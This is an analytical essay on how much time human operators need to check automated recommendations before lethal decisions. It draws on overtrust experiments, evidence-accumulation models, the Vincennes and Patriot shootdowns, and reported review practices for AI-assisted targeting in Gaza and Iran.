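The Canadian combat-identification project studied this problem with a simulated rifle-mounted device. Bryant summarises three experiments by a University of Toronto team that included Wang, Neyedli and Jamieson. The team needed a way to tell reasonable trust from excessive trust, since a person who fires after hearing "unknown" may be doing the right thing. To do this, they used response bias, a person's general readiness to fire. An experimenter who knows the share of enemies and sets the penalty for each kind of mistake can calculate the best bias for a given aid. Someone whose bias differs from that value is relying on the aid too much or too little.

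In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the device was and were often wrong. Their trust matched what they believed about its reliability, and their reliance matched their trust. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became more appropriate.

The third experiment compared ways of displaying the reliability of the automated advice. A symbol that faded as reliability fell made people better at telling friends from enemies. Showing the reliability and the identification together, instead of in separate places, helped people rely on the advice more appropriately.

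None of these remedies gave people more time, so some failures to reject bad advice come from a mistaken idea of how good the machine is, which more time would not correct. But a soldier who knows that, on average, one "unknown" in six is a friend will be more careful about all six and still not know which one to spare.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when a machine contradicts a judgement they have already made. In each of 12 trials of a simulated drone operation, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, one straight after another. Four images carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

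A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know its advice was random. It disagreed half the time, whether they were right or wrong, and nobody told them afterwards who had been correct.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
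|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates cover all judgements, including mistaken ones that people were right to change. For the laboratory experiment, the published averages allow an estimate of how often people abandoned a correct judgement. Let x be that share, and assume people were correct equally often whether or not the robot was about to disagree, as the random advice implies. Both the reversal rate and the final accuracy include the mistakes that people corrected, so subtracting one from the other removes them:

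72.1 × (1 − 2x) = 53.8 − 58.3, which gives x ≈ 0.53

When the robot disagreed, people therefore gave up about 53% of their correct judgements and about 72% of their incorrect ones, so they still had some useful memory of the symbols. The averages from the online experiment do not give a reliable figure, because the same calculation implies that people gave up correct judgements more often than incorrect ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite.

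It is tempting to call this carelessness, but many of the reversals were reasonable given what participants believed. They were unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100 before the advice. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Suppose someone thinks they are right 65% of the time and the robot 75%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the robot is right with a probability of:

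(0.35 × 0.75) / (0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.62

Given how highly people rated the robot, it made sense for them to follow it. Their mistake was to rate it so highly, and nothing in the task would have corrected that. People who kept their answer had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49), which we would expect if they were weighing the robot's advice against their own judgment.

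The last stage of each trial matters most for questions about time. Participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted, but the symbol was gone. They had seen it once, for about two-thirds of a second, and could not check it again. Holbrook and colleagues did not compare longer and shorter deliberation, so the study gives no figure for how long a check should take. It does show that unlimited time is weak protection when there is nothing left to inspect.

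The participants were university students and people recruited online, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to reproduce military targeting. An officer with live video, a second sensor and a colleague to call could check far more than the participants could. Participants were less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests that they took the imagined deaths seriously.

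### How evidence builds up to a decision

More time helps when a person can use it to gather evidence. Psychologists describe this with accumulation models, in which a person adds up clues for and against a conclusion until the total is high enough to act on.

The Canadian project developed such a model for soldiers, the Arousal-Excitation-Activation Threshold model. A soldier begins with a baseline readiness to see a target as hostile. Clues that suggest an enemy raise this readiness, and clues that suggest a friend or civilian lower it. If it crosses a threshold, the soldier treats the target as a threat. In one of Bryant's illustrations, a soldier sees a man with a rifle, which raises the soldier's readiness, then recognises him as a member of the Afghan National Police, which lowers it. The soldier then comes under fire, which pushes it over the threshold.

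In the model, an automated identification is one more clue. How far it moves the level depends on how certain the soldier thinks it is. Trust and confidence can also shift the baseline, while fatigue, fear and the soldier's reading of the rules of engagement can move the threshold.

The project tested the model with 28 Canadian reservists, who patrolled a simulated village and classified each soldier they met as friend, neutral or enemy. Some had just read a briefing that warned of a general threat. The experimenters also varied how many signs of hostility a soldier showed and how obvious those signs were.

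Stronger signs made the reservists better at recognising enemies. The warning made them readier to report enemies, but it did not make them significantly better at recognising real ones, and they mistook friends or neutrals for enemies more often. The model predicts this pattern if a warning raises the baseline without adding evidence about any particular person. However, the rise in mistakes was marginal, and the experiment measured accuracy and confidence but did not test how either changed with time. A planned field test did not take place because the team found no military exercise that allowed enough experimental control.

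Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, also found that people's readiness to fire could change while their ability to tell friends from enemies stayed the same. They made some of the distinguishing features, such as uniform or behaviour, unreliable. When friends might look like enemies, participants became much more reluctant to shoot and so hit fewer enemies. Bryant wrote in a summary of the project a few months earlier that participants also fired on more friends, but the full report found no such effect.

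Other researchers have used accumulation models to estimate time directly. Allgood, Schryver and colleagues built one such model, decision field theory, into a simulation of how long it takes to identify ground targets from an aircraft, including the delays inside the transponder. But the general idea of accumulation is better supported than any particular version of it. Bryant concedes that nobody knows exactly how soldiers combine clues, and that different people use different strategies for the same task.

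### What extra seconds can and cannot do

A simple version of the idea shows when more time should help. Suppose a machine gives wrong advice and a person checks it for t seconds. The advice gives them an initial pull towards accepting it, of strength b. Evidence against it then comes in at an average rate v, along with random noise from glances that mislead or memories that fail. After t seconds, the total evidence for rejecting the advice has an average of vt − b. Its random spread (standard deviation) is √t, because noise partly cancels itself out over time. If the person rejects the advice whenever the total is above zero, the chance of a correct rejection is:

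P(reject) = Φ((vt − b) / √t)

Φ gives the share of cases below a given point on a bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50%. With v = 0.5 and b = 1, the chance is Φ(−0.5) = 31% after one second, Φ(0.5) = 69% after four and Φ(1.17) = 88% after nine. These values are invented, and nobody has fitted them to targeting decisions, so the way the chance rises with time matters more than the exact number of seconds.

A person also has to avoid rejecting good advice. If the advice is right, the evidence supports it, so v becomes −0.5 in the formula. The table shows rejections of both wrong and right advice, and how often the person would reach the right answer if nine out of ten recommendations were right.

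| Evidence available | Time | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (v = 0.5) | 1 s | 31% | 7% | 87% |
| Yes (v = 0.5) | 4 s | 69% | 7% | 91% |
| Yes (v = 0.5) | 9 s | 88% | 3% | 96% |
| None (v = 0) | 1 s | 16% | 16% | 77% |
| None (v = 0) | 4 s | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| None (v = 0) | 9 s | 37% | 37% | 60% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 90% of the time. A person who checks the evidence for one second is right slightly less often than that, and a person who checks it for about three and a half seconds or longer is right more often. A hurried check can therefore add more mistakes than it removes. It may still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, since accepting a wrong recommendation to strike kills the wrong person, while rejecting a right one leaves an enemy alive for the moment.

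Without evidence, the chance of rejecting wrong advice gradually rises with time but never passes 50%, and the person rejects right advice just as often. This happens because the initial pull toward accepting the advice wears off, leaving the person to choose at random. Real people might instead keep following a machine that is usually right, in which case the delay would change nothing.

Each further gain in accuracy also takes longer. With v = 0.5 and b = 1, a person needs two seconds to reach an even chance of rejecting wrong advice, about 15 seconds to reach 95% and about 25 to reach 99%. In the long run, the rate of evidence matters more than the strength of the pull. Doubling the pull lowers the chance after nine seconds from 88% to 80%, but halving the rate of evidence lowers it to 66%. Soldiers like Kogler's might therefore benefit more from goggles they can see through better than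 from a few extra seconds.

The rate can even be negative if the source used for checking contains the same error as the machine. An officer who doubts a hostile symbol may open a second screen that takes its data from the same faulty track. The second screen also shows the track as hostile, so the officer becomes more confident in the wrong answer. With v = −0.25, the chance of rejecting the advice never exceeds 16% and starts to fall after four seconds.

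Information arrives less evenly in real checking than in the formula. A call to another unit may produce nothing for 40 seconds and then settle the matter, so the call would be useless under a 30-second limit. People also stop checking when they feel sure, as in the Canadian model, and someone who trusts the machine may feel sure immediately, however much time is left.

### Making people wait

If people accept advice too quickly, a designer can force them to slow down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people online, who chose which ingredients to replace to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some of them wrong. In one version, the suggestion appeared only after a 30-second wait. In another, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In a third, they had to click to see it.

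As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

This is only indirect evidence for delay. The result pools three designs, two of which imposed no wait. In the third, the 30-second wait came before the advice, when people could form their own view without being influenced by the machine. Conditions are less favourable when the pause comes after the advice. Committing to an answer first isn't a dependable safeguard either, since Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their minds in most cases when the robot disagreed. The results may differ because people choosing ingredients could look at the meal again.

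*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of time. Participants saw a student's details and an AI's prediction of how the student would perform at school, then made their own prediction. They had 10 to 25 seconds per case, and with more time they moved away from the AI's wrong predictions more often. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. In the formula, the anchor is b, and the student's details are the evidence that gradually outweighs it.

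In a follow-up experiment, people got more time on cases where the AI was less confident. When this scheme was also explained to them, they made better decisions in cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it gives people the least time when the AI is confident and wrong, which may be when a targeting officer needs it most.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with help from an AI. The best way to present that help depended on whether people were under time pressure. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used its help differently from those who didn't, so a delay that gets some people to think may only slow others down.

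### Better judgement or only slower decisions

Supporters of forced delay say that people often accept advice by reflex, so even a short interruption gives them a chance to notice a contradiction. Critics answer that a good system is usually right, and that the delay holds up every correct recommendation to catch a few wrong ones.

The illustrative model gives a rough estimate of what longer checks achieve. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the person spends nine seconds on each check instead of one. They catch about six more of the wrong recommendations and spend 800 more seconds checking, or about 140 seconds for each additional one caught. For a strike planned hours ahead, that delay is trivial compared with killing the wrong person. A crew facing an incoming missile does not have that much time. If the person has no evidence to check, the extra time would not help them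 catch any more errors.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. The experiments on meals and school results kept the relevant facts on the screen, where people who slowed down could find them, whereas Holbrook's task removed the decisive fact. The results do not conflict, but neither setting involved serving soldiers under threat, so it would be rash to use a specific number of seconds from one of these tasks to decide how long a weapon's operator needs.

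In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) doubt that the usual methods of having a machine explain its advice help people check it faster. They argue that offline explanations are poorly suited to the time-critical physical work of soldiers, police and rescue workers who get AI support through extended-reality displays. A soldier watching a doorway can take in a fading symbol, like the one in the Canadian experiment, more easily than a paragraph of reasons.

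People given extra time may also spend it on another task. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues studied students who each had to steer five simulated drones around hazards. Some got a flashing cue as soon as a drone was on course for a hazard. Others got it later, when a model that tracked their eye movements predicted that they would miss the hazard. The late cue led to more perceptual errors, such as failing to notice the hazard in time, while the early cue led to more errors of memory and planning. Gartenberg and colleagues had predicted the memory and planning errors because a person with time to spare may look at the hazard, deal with something else first and not get back to it.

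These cues were warnings about flight paths, not recommendations to strike, but an officer with a queue of targets could easily do the same. If the software locks the approve button for ten seconds, the officer can spend those seconds reading the next recommendation and then approve the first one without checking it.

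## Two air-defence shootdowns: USS Vincennes in 1988 and a Patriot battery in 2003

Air-defence crews have little control over how long they can spend checking an aircraft or missile, because it keeps coming closer. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. Official inquiries found that the Vincennes crew misread correct data, while the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from their system.

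### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report forms the main part of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, so they could compare the tapes with the crew's recollections.

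In this timeline, the times are in UTC and the distances from the ship are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | Distance and altitude | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The crew start sending radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator sees a military identification code and reports a possible F-14 |
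| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The crew tell their commander they will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Shortly afterwards, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The crew launch two missiles |

The first missile hit the airliner 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the ship's radar detected it. The distances on the tapes suggest that the decision to fire came roughly six and a half minutes after detection. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that it came after 7 minutes and 5 seconds, which can't be right because it would leave three seconds for the missiles to launch and fly eight miles.

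Captain Will Rogers had much less time than that. Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The firing order came at 06:54:05, so he would have heard about the aircraft at about 06:50:25, just as the F-14 report was going round the control room. According to Crist, the first thing Rogers heard was that an F-14 was approaching and not answering warnings, so he never assessed the aircraft without that label. He was also directing the fight against the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment across the control room.

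Aegis crews can fire manually or enter rules in advance, known as doctrine, that let the system carry out parts of an engagement by itself. The US Department of Defense removed the section on the ship's doctrine before publication, but the recorded actions show that people decided to fire. The air-warfare coordinator confirmed the order to engage, an operator pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned the firing key. One of the ship's short-range guns was in automatic mode, but its hold-fire setting was on.

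### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the identify-friend-or-foe equipment. Any aircraft can reply with a Mode III code, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent only Mode III. The operator in charge of identification selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his equipment did not follow it unless he moved the setting by hand, so it was still picking up replies from the airfield. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying its signal to the ship. Like the late map in Bryant and Smith's experiment, the equipment was showing information about a place the aircraft had already left.

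US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis never recorded it in its own queries of the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the others up to date on the aircraft, queried it again and received only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the same man reported that it was losing altitude. According to Crist, he said it was dropping 1,000 feet per mile, although the altitude on his console was rising. Three other people in the control room also believed the aircraft was descending, but it isn't clear that they concluded this independently. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on his own console. The large displays Rogers was using could not show altitude.

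Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and the others may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his screen.

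Testimony cannot settle this, because memories of the last minute are unreliable. Several crew members remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. The tapes show it at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it was falling into the sea. Some of what people remembered seeing before the decision probably happened after it.

Some people nearby suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said so about three minutes before the launch, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, an operator identified the aircraft as a regular passenger flight. A colleague remembered that the two of them had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but that officer did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft to be no threat, based on its course,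 the absence of radar signals from it, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and earlier experience. The published timeline does not show that Rogers heard any of this from the Sides.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

In 2003, a Patriot system misled its crew by classifying an RAF Tornado as an incoming missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them.

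The crew queried the track and received no friendly reply. The track met all the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The board found several contributory causes, including the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify hostile missiles. The computer relied partly on their flight path and partly on the lack of a friendly reply. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough that a jet starting its descent could meet them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

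A fault in the Tornado kept it from sending the friendly reply. Its encrypted identification signal, Mode 4, had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered a query at any point in the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know that friendly systems could not identify them.

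The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled every mode, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The Patriot crew also had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning here that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

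Patriot crews' training gave them little reason to doubt the symbol. They learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats but spent little time on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found similar weaknesses across the Patriot force. Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The panel also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

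In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and, later, a US Navy F-18. That is about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, so a crew could go through a whole war without seeing such a mistake. But two of the 11 targets the batteries engaged, or 18%, were friendly. The Patriot crew needed to know how often a symbol that called for a launch was wrong, and that rate could be high even if few sorties ended in a mistaken shootdown.

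### How long the Patriot crew had

The Ministry of Defence states that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy paper that proposes a five-second minimum before lethal engagements, puts the operator's time from detecting the aircraft to hitting it at less than ten seconds.

The two sources measure different intervals, but this does not explain the discrepancy. The time from detection to impact includes the missile's flight, so it should be longer than the time available for the decision. Both figures could be right only if the crew fired almost immediately, with most of their minute left. The ten seconds would then be a measure of how quickly they acted rather than of the time they had to decide.

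The crew had about one minute, according to the best-supported estimate, which comes from the board of inquiry. The board had access to witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. ARI gives no source for its figure, and the public summary of the Defense Science Board's report does not state how much time the crew had.

The summary doesn't specify how much of that minute the crew used. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which suggests that they fired with some time to spare.

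### A second look that failed

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which requires an operator's approval to fire, and an automatic mode, which gives the operator only a veto. The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery was using when it destroyed the Tornado, but it does say that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the shot.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, helped the Army investigate both friendly-fire shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces them to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. He writes that this mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it could not reliably handle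 unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident, then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the risks. He says a specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

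After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries, meaning only to prepare, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found the Navy F-18, and the missile destroyed it.

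The standby setting had given the officer extra time, but his order to prepare also removed the only barrier to firing. An investigating board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and based on hindsight. He said the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do.

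Hawley sees the Army's expectations of its crews as the deeper problem. A general described their work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley links this to the out-of-the-loop problem, which he also expects in self-driving cars. He thinks an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the official procedures.

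The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and relied too much on drills, and that operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those in 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

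### The case for not waiting

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, defended Rogers's decision in his review of Fogarty's report. Rogers was already under attack from Iranian boats. An aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying towards him at five to six miles a minute and was not answering warnings. Crowe wrote that Rogers could not clear up every ambiguity and still protect his ship, and that he had no other prudent choice.

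The threat made waiting dangerous. Iraqi aircraft had attacked USS Stark by mistake the year before, and afterwards US commanders received clearer instructions that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. The US Department of Defense report gives the range of Iranian Maverick missiles as up to 13 miles, so a hostile aircraft carrying them could have attacked before Rogers gave his order. Crowe added that Rogers was running out of time to use his own missiles.

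The evidence that seemed to point to an airliner was weak. The flight had left 27 minutes late and did not match the schedule in the control room. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and air routes, so neither the code nor the route could prove that this aircraft was harmless. In the month before, US ships in the area had issued 150 warnings to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

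But some of the evidence for an attack was also weak. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the emergency frequency. Rogers also found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air route, although the route was 20 miles wide.

Crowe said at a press conference that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). This standard puts the burden of proof on the unknown aircraft, and with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week over the Gulf, it was likely to endanger an airliner eventually.

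The Patriot crew had a similar defence. If the symbol was correct, a missile was about to hit their radar, and waiting to be certain could have killed them. The inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement. Firing quickly also worked against the ballistic missiles that Patriot was there to stop. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success against the nine Iraqi missiles. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

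These arguments justify firing before a deadline, but not necessarily well before it. They also take the crews' information as fixed, although better equipment or a quick check could have changed it.

### What extra time might have changed

No one can test whether more time would have changed either outcome, but it probably would have helped in the Tornado case. The aircraft was descending to land, and its flight path would soon have stopped looking like a missile's. The Patriot crew would have gained this evidence just by waiting, and the board thought the system would probably then have corrected itself.

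But an extra five seconds might not have been enough, depending on how soon the flight path would have changed. Working communications could have helped more than a longer wait. With a direct link to headquarters, the crew might have learned within their minute that a pair of Tornados was returning to base. Trying to get an answer through the other battery could have taken most of that minute.

For Flight 655, extra time alone would probably have changed little. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he held off for nearly a minute and a half because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. His information got worse during that time, as he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Another ten seconds of reports from the same people might only have made him more certain.

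Ten seconds spent checking the altitude could have been much more useful. Between 16 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed at about 30 feet per second. At its speed, the reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile would have been about 107 feet per second. Two readings five seconds apart would have shown a gain of about 150 feet, rather than the loss of about 530 feet expected from the reports. Even a single reading would have shown about 12,000 feet instead of the 7,800 that people later remembered. During the ten-second check, the aircraft would have come about one mile closer.

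The reviewers disagreed about whether this would have stopped Rogers. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Relying only on that data would also have removed the military code behind the F-14 label. Correcting the altitude alone would have made the aircraft look less like an attacker, but Rogers would still have seen an apparent F-14 coming towards him and ignoring his warnings, so the decision could have gone either way.

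The two crews were not solely responsible for these errors. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses both shootdowns to argue that flaws in weapons procurement and software development contribute to such disasters. On the Vincennes, the large displays did not show altitude, and the identification equipment could keep picking up signals from an airfield after the selected aircraft had left. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into fixing both problems. The changes would not have given Rogers more time, but they could have removed the two strongest signs that he was facing an attack.

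## Approving strikes on people: what the driving figures leave out

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery were short of time because they thought something was about to attack them. An officer who approves an air strike on a man asleep at home faces no such deadline. Yet the best-known reported review time for such strikes is about 20 seconds. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call.

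### Twenty seconds for each name

According to the investigation, Lavender is software that gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looks for people whose phone use and contacts resemble those of known members. Officers set a cutoff score, and anyone above it became a potential target. At the peak, about 37,000 people were above the cutoff. Other software alerted officers when one of these people came home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

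The sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. The 20-second figure comes from one of them, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. He said he spent about that long on each name, handled dozens a day, and had no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". His only check was whether the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice recording. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake.

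This was his own estimate of his habit, and nobody timed him or his colleagues. The investigation reports more generally that the army required no other human check of the identification before it bombed the homes of junior suspects.

Officers had checked more carefully at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. But B. also said that the army lowered the required score on days with too few targets, and that looser settings added police and civil defence workers to the lists. The 90% figure came from the sample, so more than 10% of the names may well have been wrong on those days.

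The Israeli military (IDF) disputes most of this in a statement published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

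Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. The IDF's statement doesn't include a review time. One of its denials is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of a military data science centre. In the lecture, which +972 obtained footage of, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and added that people make the final decisions. The IDF had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

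*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's coverage is not independent confirmation. The 20-second figure therefore remains an unverified claim from one anonymous officer, though it fits what his colleagues said about how little the army asked them to check.

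### Why critics call it too short

Twenty seconds is longer than participants needed on most measures in the driving experiments, but they spent the time on the question the experimenters were asking. B. spent his twenty seconds checking whether the target was a man, which could reveal that Lavender had wrongly marked a woman but not that it had wrongly marked a civilian man. He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Even ten minutes of listening for a male voice would not reveal that the phone had passed to another man.

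Suppose that 10 of 100 names are wrong and that three of those 10 are women. A perfect check of whether the voice is male removes the three women and leaves seven mistakes among 97 names, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 7%. The share of women is invented, but whatever the share, more time on the same check cannot remove the men listed by mistake.

Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that such a superficial check can never satisfy the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, even if officers used it only occasionally. Her objection would still apply if B. had taken a minute. The checks that could have exposed a borrowed phone take longer than 20 seconds, and B. says the army did not ask for them.

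### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and proposes targets. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that after three weeks the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

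None of these reports gives the time anyone spent reviewing a target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He was offering an informed opinion and gave no number.

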